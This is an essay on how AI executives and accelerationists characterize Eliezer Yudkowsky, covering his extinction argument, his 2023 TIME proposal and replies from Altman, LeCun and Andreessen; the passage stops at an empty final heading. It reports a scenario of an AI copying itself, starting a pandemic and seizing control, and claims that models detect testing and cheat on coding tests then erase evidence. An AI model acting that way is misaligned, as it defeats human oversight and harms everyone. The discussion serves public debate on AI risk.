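# How AI industry leaders and accelerationists have characterized Eliezer Yudkowsky

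## What Yudkowsky argues and why the industry answered him

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and AI researcher who has warned for about twenty years that machines far more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone. He is self-taught and has no high school or university education. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which he founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning that became the main online hub of the "rationalist" community. Since 2023 he has called on governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. Executives, scientists and investors who want development to continue have answered him, and much of their answer is about Yudkowsky himself: how much he shaped the field, whether he is competent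 to judge it, and what sort of following he leads.

Yudkowsky originally wanted to build advanced AI himself. As a teenager he took up transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. According to the New Statesman (2025), his early text "Coding a Transhuman AI" attracted the collaborators with whom he set up the institute, whose goal was to create such an AI. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) described how he lost faith in this plan around 2002. He had stopped picturing intelligence as something like a person and begun to picture it as a process that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes, which depend entirely on the goal it is given. He now saw that the AI he had designed in 1997 would "definitely, no two ways about it, pointlessly wipe out the human species". It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose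 tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He had missed this for six years. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he concluded he had to stop and admit "I'm not ready."

In this episode from the early 2000s, Yudkowsky was confidently wrong about AI, which critics can hold against him, but he also gave up a cherished plan when the argument went against it, which admirers can credit. His pessimism since then has been much steadier.

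### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Yudkowsky warns about superintelligence, and in his recent work he avoids the term AGI because people disagree so much about what it means.

Timelines are estimates of how long until AGI exists. Yudkowsky is confident that superintelligence will come if nobody stops it, but he is much less sure when, so an incorrect predicted date would only slightly weaken his central claim.

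Takeoff speed is the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A hard takeoff takes hours to weeks, and a slow one takes years. People who expect a hard takeoff usually argue that an AI good at AI research could improve its own design, and that the improved version could do the same. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this online in late 2008. Hanson expected progress to come gradually and from many places at once, while Yudkowsky thought a single system might race ahead of everyone else. Takeoff speed matters for safety because a slow takeoff would leave people time to find and correct their mistakes.

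### The argument

Yudkowsky's latest full statement of his case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers that he wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Three chapters tell a story about an AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence.

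The argument starts from how engineers make modern AI. Kraus (2025) lays it out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book. To make a language model, engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure and run a fairly simple procedure that adjusts them over trillions of words of text, rather than writing the model's behavior line by line. Nobody can read the finished numbers and tell what the system will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted".

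The next claim is that training for success produces something that works like wanting, without implying emotion. A chess program defends its queen because doing so helps it win, and it is natural to describe the program as wanting to win. Companies are now training AI agents to carry out long tasks on their own, and on this view that training rewards the same persistence in much wider fields.

But the goals that emerge may not be the ones the trainers intended. The authors compare this to evolution. Natural selection favored organisms that survived and reproduced, and it produced people who crave ice cream. That craving came from selection in one environment and has different effects in another. Similarly, a system that behaved helpfully throughout training might turn out to be pursuing something nobody chose once it had far more power and options.

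A superintelligence with such goals would not have to hate people, who would be in the way or, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "made of atoms it can use for something else". He and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. They expect the superintelligence to win any conflict because computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire and a program can copy itself in minutes.

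The last step explains why Yudkowsky wants to stop rather than proceed carefully. Engineers normally learn from failures, but he argues that nobody would survive the first serious failure with a superintelligence to learn from it. Engineers also could not count on a warning. Yudkowsky (2026) points out in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that current models can often detect when someone is testing them, and that some have cheated on coding tests and then removed the evidence.

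Few people in the field would dispute the argument's opening premise, that nobody fully understands what goes on inside AI systems. The later steps are less secure. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could pause the process, try out clever test cases and make changes, whereas AI companies have thousands. Intelligence is also not the same as power, and a takeover would be harder with better security at AI companies and biology laboratories, or with cheap AI monitors that read everything a stronger system writes. People might also use one generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans could not tell its good solutions from its bad ones.

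The last of these disagreements is probably the crux. Yudkowsky and Soares assume a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI strong enough to kill everyone, so that methods tested on the weak ones fail on the strong one. Kraus finds that they never explain why the break should be so sharp. A hard takeoff would explain it, but in a slow one each generation differs only a little from the one before, and step-by-step safety work has a better chance. A reader can therefore accept most of the argument and still regard extinction as a serious risk rather than a near certainty. Yudkowsky does not take that position. The journalist Kevin Roose, whose New York Times profile DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*, recalls that at their first meeting Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill Roose at 99.5%, a more precise figure than the published argument can yield.

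### The 2023 essay

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky did not sign it because, as he explained in TIME on March 29, he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Under his proposal, states would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI), cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. They would also track every GPU sold and make agreements to keep the work from moving abroad. He might have exempted AI systems that worked only on biology, but would have dropped that exception at once if it complicated matters.

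Later charges against him depend on the wording of the passage about enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence reports show that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, governments should fear "a shooting conflict between nations" less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the next paragraph, he wrote that diplomats should make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

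He proposed that states take military action against a data center operating in violation of an international ban. He did not call on private citizens to attack anything. In notes added over the next two days, which accompany a repost of the TIME essay, he distinguished the force that backs any law from unlawful violence and denied suggesting nuclear strikes. The nuclear risk he meant was that the other country might retaliate. His one substantive concession to critics was that threatening to strike a non-signatory would be extraordinary, since most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, though he cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He also wrote that he did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

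Yudkowsky had been less careful in an older interview, which a reader quoted in a comment on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Asked to imagine a world that had survived, he described a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons. Another reader supplied his retraction, in which he said he had been speaking off the cuff and wrote, "I recant and apologize for that phrasing and example". People who attribute a nuclear threat to him are therefore relying on a remark that he has withdrawn and that never appeared in the essay. By 2026 he had made the proposal more specific. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he proposes gathering the most advanced AI chips into a limited number of data centers under international supervision, and he states that any strike on an illegal data center should use conventional weapons.

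### Who answered, and what they had at stake

The essay gave the industry good reason to respond. Yudkowsky asked governments to end the work the leading AI companies were staking their future on. He criticized OpenAI for planning to have a future AI solve the safety problem, and DeepMind because, he wrote, it had no plan. A reporter then raised the subject at a White House press briefing. Even a cautious company could do little to satisfy him. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* observes that in their 2025 book, he and Soares do not present slower development as an option, and that they would close even Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI executive Ilya Sutskever started.

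Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022 and was then raising billions of dollars to train larger models. He told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he held no equity in the company, but his job and his place in history depended on its success.

Yann LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which published its Llama models for others to download and adapt, so a limit on training would have directly affected his employer. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for helping develop the neural networks behind today's AI. He also had a scientific position to defend, that language models alone would never reach human-level intelligence.

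Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns stakes in many AI start-ups, and he sits on Meta's board. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, helped launch effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Its members, known as accelerationists, want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose efforts to slow it. Verdon also founded Extropic, a start-up that designs AI chips, and a shrinking worldwide cap on computing power would hurt companies that sell them. Peter Thiel, another investor among the critics, differs from both men because he had helped pay for the institute's early conferences.

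None of these interests proves a claim false, but each is a reason to check the claim more carefully. Altman could profit from AI and still be right that it is manageable, and LeCun's view of language models would be just as true or false if he had never worked for Meta. The same applies to Yudkowsky, who has built his public standing on a single warning, has a book to sell and founded an institute that depends on donations. He would lose a great deal by admitting now that superintelligence was likely to be safe.

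Yudkowsky also comments on his opponents' psychology, writing in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that AI founders and their investors "have been selected to be blind to difficulties". He has a point, since a person who thought the technology would kill everyone would be less likely to start a company to build it. But selection affects his side as well, because someone who thought the danger was small would be unlikely to spend twenty years at an institute devoted to preventing it.

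Critics make three sorts of claim about Yudkowsky, and different evidence bears on each. Claims about his influence, such as Altman's suggestion that he had a part in the funding of DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI, are historical and can be tested against dates, documents and the memories of the people involved. Claims about his competence, which LeCun mainly makes, can be tested against his training, research and record of predictions. They carry the most weight with readers who cannot judge the argument for themselves and have to decide whom to trust. Claims about his motives or his following, which Andreessen and e/acc favor, are the hardest to test and settle the least, since a man with a devoted following and an apocalyptic message may still be right about what a superintelligence would do.

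## Altman's credit and LeCun's dismissals

Taken at face value, Sam Altman's best-known remarks about Yudkowsky are compliments. On February 3, 2023, about eight weeks before the TIME essay, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, had helped DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought, get funding when hardly anyone respectable would discuss the subject, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". In a follow-up, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky might someday "deserve the Nobel Peace Prize" for this work.

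Altman's praise is strange because Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone, and journalists suspected a joke at Yudkowsky's expense. A Bloomberg newsletter, reposted as *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), compared Altman's posts to "rubbing salt in a wound". Yudkowsky told the newsletter's writer that he could not know whether Altman was trolling him, and Altman declined to comment.

Three weeks after the posts, Altman published a selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes, Elon Musk's former partner. *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI Researcher?* (2023), published in the small technology newsletter Smoking Robot, took the photo as Altman's retort to a critic. It also questioned whether the photo was real, since Yudkowsky had said in December that he could not remember meeting Altman. TIME (2023) later described it as an ordinary, badly lit selfie of an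 unlikely pair. The Bloomberg writer thought it might show that the feud was milder than it looked.

Yudkowsky said on a podcast that February that OpenAI's founding had left him weeping alone at night, thinking that "this is what humanity will elect to do". In the *Full Transcript* of his interview on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, he calls the heads of the major laboratories "openly contemptuous" of the danger, though he does not name Altman there.

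Altman probably meant the substance of what he wrote. It matched a view he published at length the same month, and he had shown a draft of that essay to Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and later co-author, which would be odd if he only wanted to mock Yudkowsky. But he may also have intended a dig, since he must have known how Yudkowsky would feel about such a superlative and didn't take an easy opportunity to say he was serious.

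### Why speed might earn a peace prize

Altman seems to have mentioned the prize because of his view of timelines and takeoff speeds. In the February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest of the four combinations of timeline (short or long) and takeoff (slow or fast).

Altman preferred short timelines as well as a slow takeoff because he thought an early start made a slow takeoff more likely. His argument depends on that link, since if takeoff were going to be slow either way, a few extra years of preparation could only help. His reason was what researchers call a compute overhang. If AI companies stopped training larger models for ten years while factories went on making better chips, developers could use ten years of new hardware all at once when training resumed, and capabilities might jump.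 If they start early, they use the hardware as it arrives and progress comes in smaller steps.

He also thought short timelines would make it easier for developers to coordinate. In 2023 only a handful of companies were near the frontier, most of them Western, and several of their leaders said they took the danger seriously. Later there might be many more companies, including some whose leaders did not. Supporters add that safety researchers would learn more from a year studying systems close to AGI than from a year studying today's weak ones. If all this is right, someone who sped up AGI while trying to delay it did the world a service.

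The weak point in this argument is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. If AI systems become able to improve themselves quickly, takeoff will be fast whenever it starts, and an early start just leaves less time to prepare. Altman partly acknowledged this in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where he wrote that even a transition that began slowly would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages", which are the stages Yudkowsky worries about. The overhang argument is also weaker now, because it relies on a limited supply of chips and OpenAI has since announced some of the largest data center projects in the world.

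OpenAI defended releasing its models step by step so that society could adapt. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that a company following this reasoning would wait to release each model until society had adapted to the previous one and safety researchers had learned all they could from it. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February. Soares thought Altman's edits to the draft made room for more points of view but did not resolve their main disagreements.

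Altman kept to the slow-takeoff view for at least two more years. Fortune (2025) placed him in the slow, "or at least, slowish", camp after he published his essay "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025. Yet in the same essay he imagined AI helping researchers do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", and the one-month pace would be hard to tell apart from the hard takeoff he hoped to avoid.

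In September 2026, Altman brought up the Nobel Peace Prize again, predicting that Trump and Xi Jinping would share it if they could agree on AI (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). He wanted shared rules for developing, testing and monitoring advanced systems, with oversight by both countries or an international body, and he thought the deal could fit on one page. He said that neither country should risk losing control of an AI to beat the other. Asked whether a ban on AI that continuously improves itself would be enough, he said probably not.

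In 2023 Altman suggested the prize for Yudkowsky, whom he credited with making AGI come sooner. In 2026 he suggested it for two leaders who would hold AGI developers to common limits. The two remarks do not strictly contradict each other, because his case for short timelines had always included coordination. But international oversight of AI development is much closer to what Yudkowsky had asked for than anything in the 2023 posts, even though Altman wants rules for building the technology and Yudkowsky wants nobody to build it. Altman's mention of the prize may not mean much, because Trump has often said he deserves one.

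### Did Yudkowsky speed up AI?

Altman's factual claim does not depend on whether he was teasing. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, writes in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman, that Yudkowsky's ideas influenced DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel. Thiel, who already gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, became one of DeepMind's early investors. He was also close to Altman, and the two talked about AI in the years before OpenAI existed.

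According to the Bloomberg newsletter, Yudkowsky also helped convince Musk to take the danger of AI seriously, and in 2015 Musk and Altman founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that was supposed to make AI safer. Yudkowsky's work had influenced the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Altman recommended on his blog early in 2015.

The specific parts of Altman's claim are fairly well supported. Yudkowsky did help DeepMind get funded. Altman knows firsthand what mattered in the decision to start OpenAI, although he has an interest in crediting Yudkowsky, since doing so makes a fierce critic of his company partly responsible for its existence. Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears have reached a similar conclusion. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, once cited the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest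 effects of worry about AI risk was the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI, though Berger did not say that Nielsen was right.

Yudkowsky told clever, ambitious people that AGI was possible, that it would matter more than anything else in history, and that it would go terribly wrong if careless people built it. Some of them decided that they had better build it themselves, as Yudkowsky had when he was young.

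"More than anyone else" is a much larger claim, and neither Hagey's account nor anything else Altman offered supports it. Introducing DeepMind's founders to an investor sped up the company only if they would otherwise have struggled to find the money, and they might well have found it elsewhere. Yudkowsky also contributed little to the technology itself. Modern AI came out of decades of work on neural networks by people such as Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun, graphics chips first designed for video games, and the transformer (the "T" in ChatGPT), a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Without any one of these, today's language models would look very different or would have arrived later, which is harder to say of Yudkowsky. Altman himself would be a strong candidate for that description, since the release of ChatGPT set off the race among the big technology companies.

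Yudkowsky agrees with part of this history. He told Bankless that he had been alarmed since 2015, when it "became obvious that this is how it was going to go down", and he has said that Musk badly damaged humanity's chances by launching OpenAI. He and Altman both think OpenAI's founding mattered a great deal, but they disagree about whether it was good. If Yudkowsky did help start the race, that would be a reason to doubt his judgment about strategy, or to regret his warning, but the warning that superintelligence would be dangerous could still be correct.

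### LeCun and Yudkowsky on Twitter

Yann LeCun gave Yudkowsky no credit. The two argued on Twitter in April 2023, a few weeks after the TIME essay, first about how to control AI and soon about who was doing more harm.

LeCun began his case by comparing superhuman AI to corporations. He argued that people already know how to set goals for entities more powerful than any individual, because they have done it for as long as they have lived in groups, today through corporate law. A corporation can do things no employee could do alone, yet in his account laws keep it more or less in line with the common good. He questioned why a superhuman AI should be so different.

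Yudkowsky answered that a large group of people is not superhuman in the way that matters. He granted that all of Meta's employees with spears could overrun one defender with a spear, but said that thinking does not add up like that. In a game against the rest of the world, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a huge number of people led by four grandmasters. Yudkowsky doubted that Meta's whole staff would exceed the mathematician John von Neumann "for brilliance in every dimension".

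Chess makes his argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Players get one move at a time, so adding more players does not help much, whereas a company designing an airliner can split the work among thousands of engineers and produce something no genius could. But the abilities that worry Yudkowsky, such as finding a legal loophole or a way to deceive a supervisor, are closer to chess, and a group may do little better at them than its best member's best idea. The history of corporations is not very reassuring either. The British East India Company conquered large parts of India, and lawmakers took generations to bring it under control. Corporate law developed through failures like that one, but Yudkowsky's central point is that people would not get to learn from a first failure with a superintelligence.

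LeCun then turned to the effects of Yudkowsky's warnings. He said the scaremongering was already hurting people, and that a high school student had written to him about becoming depressed after reading that AI would end the world. Yudkowsky replied that LeCun, as a leading employee of Facebook, had contributed to "a *lot* of cases of teenage depression", but admitted in the same post that LeCun's conduct could not excuse his own. His main argument was that if an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, students getting depressed by the news is not a good reason to keep quiet about it. LeCun replied that this asteroid did not exist.

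That returned them to their original disagreement, since whether the warnings are cruel depends mostly, though not entirely, on whether they are true. A person can warn about a real danger with more certainty than the evidence allows, and the overstatement harms the teenagers it frightens. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked that spring for advice for high school students, Yudkowsky told them not to expect long lives. LeCun had a fair complaint about that sort of remark, even if he was wrong about the asteroid. The jab about Facebook was less relevant, as LeCun ran a research laboratory and it is not clear how much he had to do with the algorithms that choose what users see.

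LeCun also questioned Yudkowsky's training. He wrote that an essential part of becoming a scientist is learning how to avoid fooling yourself, and that you learn this by doing a PhD, getting your research past an advisor and "getting your publications to survive peer review".

Around the same time, LeCun used the word "Yuddite", a pun on Yudkowsky's name and "Luddite", in a Facebook discussion with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. LeCun had claimed that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, gave any significant probability to AI killing everyone. Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had signed the letter asking for a pause and that Hinton had just called such an outcome "not inconceivable". LeCun replied that Bengio was worried about political, economic and environmental disruption, and that he doubted Bengio feared a "Yuddite-style uncontrollable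 'hard takeoff'".

The joke is good but misleading. The Luddites objected to machines that would lower their wages and replace their work with worse goods, and they were largely right about what would happen to them. Yudkowsky, who once hoped to build superintelligence himself, is not objecting to lost wages. LeCun also turned out to be wrong about his colleagues. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio, along with Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

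### The technical case and the credentials

LeCun's arguments about machines are much stronger than his remarks about Yudkowsky. He thinks that nobody yet knows how to design a superintelligence, and that until someone has at least a "semi credible design", arguing about how to make it safe is like debating the sex of angels. He does not expect the eventual system to be a language model, and he thinks its designers will give it goals and build in limits on how it may pursue them. He regards the idea that intelligent machines will naturally want to dominate people as preposterous: "They would have to be specifically designed to do so." If engineers cannot work out how to make such a system safe, he thinks the worst that can happen is that they will not deploy it.

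The first part of LeCun's argument is strong. Engineers usually make things safe by building early versions and improving them, and it is hard to see how anyone could have designed airliner safety before there were airplanes. Yudkowsky replies that developers grow a modern AI's goals rather than design them. LeCun would need a method that reliably puts the intended goals into the machine, and he had a research program for this rather than a working system. His sentence about domination also does not address Yudkowsky's argument that an AI could want power without anyone designing it to, because power is useful for almost any goal it might end up with.

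The promise not to deploy a dangerous system is weaker. It depends on the developer recognizing the danger in time and on every competitor showing the same restraint. If LeCun is counting on people to see the threat and stop, he ought to want good tests for dangerous abilities and institutions with the power to halt a project. That position differs from saying there is no threat, and it means he and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to, though they would still disagree about how much warning people will get.

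That may be why LeCun insisted that a hard takeoff is "utterly impossible". He had reasons to think it unlikely, since building chips and running experiments take time however clever the researcher is. But "utterly impossible" is too strong a claim about machines nobody has built, and even a takeoff lasting several months would leave governments and companies very little time to act.

LeCun was right that Yudkowsky lacks the usual credentials. The best reason to care is that a PhD forces people to defend their ideas before experts who have no reason to be kind, and Yudkowsky did most of his work outside that system. A reader who cannot follow the technical argument has good reason to trust a Turing Award winner over a stranger with no degree.

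Credentials cannot settle the matter in LeCun's favor, because the two researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him came to think that AI might cause human extinction. The field has not entirely ignored Yudkowsky's work, either. He has published chapters with academic presses and papers at AI workshops, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss his proposals in their standard AI textbook. Peer review is also better at catching errors in experiments and proofs than at judging forecasts about a technology that does not exist yet, including both Yudkowsky's and LeCun's.

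Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who used to work at MIRI, has argued that LeCun's attitude was partly a reaction to the rudeness of safety advocates. Yudkowsky's sympathizers, discussing the Twitter exchange online, were indeed rude about LeCun, calling him a troll and suggesting that he could not understand the danger because his salary depended on not understanding it. One proposed telling Mark Zuckerberg about LeCun's views so that Meta would replace him. Yudkowsky had already told Bankless that eminent scientists who made fun of his position were "making up arguments rather than deeply considering things". Critch's explanation is plausible, but it can explain only part of LeCun's attitude. LeCun had been calling fears of an AI takeover misguided for years before 2023, and his confidence follows naturally from his belief that language models are a dead end.

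By 2025 LeCun was directing his harshest criticism at Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who warns about AI while building some of the most capable systems. LeCun argued that someone who believes such warnings but keeps working toward AGI must either be dishonest or think that only he is fit to control it. Whether or not this is fair to Amodei, it does not apply to Yudkowsky, who wants Anthropic to stop working toward AGI too.

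## The charge of a cult: Andreessen, e/acc and Thiel

In June 2023, about ten weeks after Yudkowsky's TIME essay, Marc Andreessen claimed that the people who feared extinction by AI had formed a cult. He made the claim in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), an article on the website of his venture firm, a16z. In it he considers five dangers that people attribute to AI and accepts only one, that it will help bad people do bad things.

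Andreessen first disputes the claim that AI could decide to kill everyone, which he calls a "category error". He argues that AI is math and code that people build, own and control. Animals fight to survive because they evolved to, he says, but a computer program did not evolve, and AI will no more come alive "than your toaster will". He then asks what observation could refute the prediction, and how anyone would know that danger was getting close. He says believers mostly answer that he can't prove it won't happen, yet they demand bans and even airstrikes. He finds this so unscientific and extreme that he questions their motives, which he says he "would normally not do". He suggests that some AI scientists play up the danger of their work to advertise its importance, that other people earn their living from the fear, and that a cult is behind the most extreme demands.

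The essay never names Yudkowsky, but its passage about "military airstrikes on datacenters" links to his TIME essay. Andreessen did not name him either when he discussed AI risk a few weeks later in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. He singled out Nick Bostrom instead, calling his *Superintelligence* the "catechism urtext" of the doomers, a mostly hostile label for people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, in notes on Andreessen's essay, complained that it treated about the most extreme critic available as typical of everyone worried about AI. That generalization is unfair to the others, but its unfairness doesn't answer the charge against Yudkowsky himself.

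### The toaster argument

Andreessen has a good reply to anyone who thinks AI must crave conquest because people do, but his essay does not address Yudkowsky's example of a chess program that defends its queen without being alive. Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen insists that AI wants nothing, yet he promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate". Andreessen could say he is only describing how the software will behave. But Yudkowsky can describe a dangerous AI in the same way, without first settling whether it really wants anything.

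The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a reply disputing the claim that people will control AI because they own it. He argued that AI could become more powerful than any human, and that good intentions do not guarantee control, since the scientists who built the Chernobyl reactor did not want a meltdown. This seems right, and even a reader who thinks Yudkowsky's talk of goals is confused can accept it.

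In the interview, Andreessen did respond to one version of the argument about goals. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Their usual example is a superintelligence that turns the world into paperclips because someone told it to make paperclips. Andreessen thought this required a machine smart enough to escape every control but too stupid to want anything better. He added that chatbots were already good at moral reasoning. But skill at discussing ethics is weak evidence of how a system will act, since even a con artist can understand honesty. His interviewer also pointed out that Andreessen himself separates intelligence from motives, since he expects enormous intelligence with no will at all.

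Stratechery asked what would change his mind. He said he would worry if an AI began deciding to do devious things, such as building its own chip plants or hiring someone to kill him. These are real tests, but an AI that could pass them might be hard to switch off.

### Who called for violence

Andreessen writes that the believers' position "is already calling for physical violence". In one sense this is accurate, since people could die in the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed or in a war that followed. His defenders understate the danger when they compare the proposal to ordinary law enforcement, because penalties such as fines don't carry the risks of an airstrike on a nuclear power.

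But Andreessen also lists "nuclear war" among the measures believers argue for, and later adds nuclear strikes on unregulated AI. Yudkowsky proposed neither, though he did accept a risk of nuclear retaliation, which is alarming enough. The same mistake had come up in April. Birdwatch Archive (2023), which collects the corrections Twitter users propose for one another's posts, includes an April 2 note on a post about the TIME essay. According to the note, Yudkowsky had called for international treaties, not nuclear strikes. The archive does not identify who wrote the post, and it lists the note as still needing more ratings. The note is right about nuclear strikes, but it leaves out the conventional ones and so makes the essay sound milder than it was.

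Andreessen then compares AI worriers to California cults such as the Manson Family and the Peoples Temple. Members of those cults killed people on their own authority, while Yudkowsky wants governments to act under a treaty. Supporting a war or a naval blockade also means recommending state violence, and critics can usually dispute such a policy without diagnosing its proponent. Andreessen himself wants governments to use AI for "hunting terrorists", which would probably involve violence.

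### What would make it a cult

Andreessen borrows his account of motives from the economics of regulation. During Prohibition, Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers got rich because it was illegal. He argues that reform movements attract both and that the bootleggers usually win. His example is the banking law Congress passed after the 2008 crisis, which was meant to restrain the biggest banks but, he says, left them larger. The AI bootleggers would be chief executives who want rules that keep out start-ups and open-source competitors.

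This is a sensible warning about licensing schemes, which big companies might help to write. It fits Yudkowsky's proposal badly, because he would stop those same companies from training larger models. On Andreessen's definition Yudkowsky is a Baptist, a sincere believer, and Andreessen allows that Baptists are sometimes right. But Andreessen blurs the distinction by counting anyone with a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" as a probable bootlegger. By the same reasoning, a venture capitalist with stakes in AI companies would also be suspect. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence that people are paid to attack AI, and found a Stanford project that had described many benefits of the technology and some concerns.

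To describe the cult, Andreessen copies Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserts AI in brackets. Millenarians believe that a great upheaval will soon transform society, which fits Yudkowsky fairly well. They also expect a devout group to survive the upheaval and be rewarded in a purified world, which doesn't fit him, because he expects believers to die along with everyone else. Andreessen describes the reward as a world of AI bans where the doomers are "at least acknowledged to have been correct all along", but if a ban worked, nobody would find out whether they had been correct.

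In everyday speech, a cult is a group with an unchallenged leader that cuts its members off from outsiders and makes it hard to disagree or leave. The circle around Yudkowsky resembles this in some ways. He founded its main institute and website, wrote many of its best-known texts, and predicts the end of the world. But he does not have complete authority, since he tolerates open challenges. Robin Hanson has argued with him in public since 2008, and readers of his 2026 essay on enforcement used its comment section to bring up an old remark he would rather they forgot.

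Even if the cult label fitted perfectly, it would justify only a limited conclusion. People who spend their days among others who share a fear may reinforce one another's confidence, so an outsider should probably discount a figure like Yudkowsky's 99.5%. But their social life has no bearing on whether training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose. Hinton and Bengio also came to fear extinction, after long careers in mainstream research. Andreessen says the cult has pulled in some industry experts, but if agreeing with the doomers is a symptom of the cult, no expert's agreement could count against the charge. He had himself complained that nothing could count against the doomers' prediction.

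### The accelerationists' jokes

Guillaume Verdon, posting as Beff Jezos, was happy to make his own movement, effective accelerationism, sound like a cult. On Twitter he variously called it "a memetic optimism virus", "a meta-religion", "a form of spirituality" and "not a cult". He called Extropic, his chip start-up, an "AI Manhattan Project" and joked, "If you knew what I was building, you'd try to ban it", which people like Yudkowsky really would try to do.

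The movement's usual insults for its opponents were "doomer" and, when that no longer seemed insulting enough, "decel", short for decelerationist. These terms describe Yudkowsky poorly, since he strongly favors nuclear power and most other new technology apart from AI. Verdon was reluctant to argue in person. In December 2023, after Forbes revealed his identity, Patel offered to debate him live without a moderator. Verdon declined and accused Patel of being motivated by cryptocurrency money, but agreed to debate Connor Leahy, another prominent advocate of stopping AI development.

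Yudkowsky replied that he and Verdon had little to debate, because they did not seem to disagree about what would happen. Verdon had written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning he does not mind whether intelligence continues in human bodies or in machines. Yudkowsky thought they both expected a future without people, which he found terrible and Verdon did not.

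That reply is sharp, but it leaves out a real disagreement. Verdon's manifesto predicts that conscious machines would outcompete those without consciousness, so the minds that replaced humanity would at least have experiences worth having, while Yudkowsky expects a future with nothing of value in it. If Verdon is wrong about consciousness, his plan fails even by his own standards, and he has offered little evidence that he is right. Most of his followers did not go as far. Surveys at the time suggested that only about 15% of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles would accept the end of humanity.

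Few people may ever have followed e/acc. In 2026 the AI safety researcher Katja Grace asked whether it was a movement at all. A recent documentary about AI had given Verdon perhaps more screen time than any other optimist, but Grace could think of very few other notable members, and the three or so she had met each had unusual views of their own. She suspected that journalists sustained e/acc because they needed a colorful opponent for AI safety, and that the more typical opponent was someone at OpenAI who had heard of the risk and found it too annoying to think about. If she was right, the jokes are poor evidence of what the industry thinks of Yudkowsky, even if people repeated them often.

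### Opponents who argued

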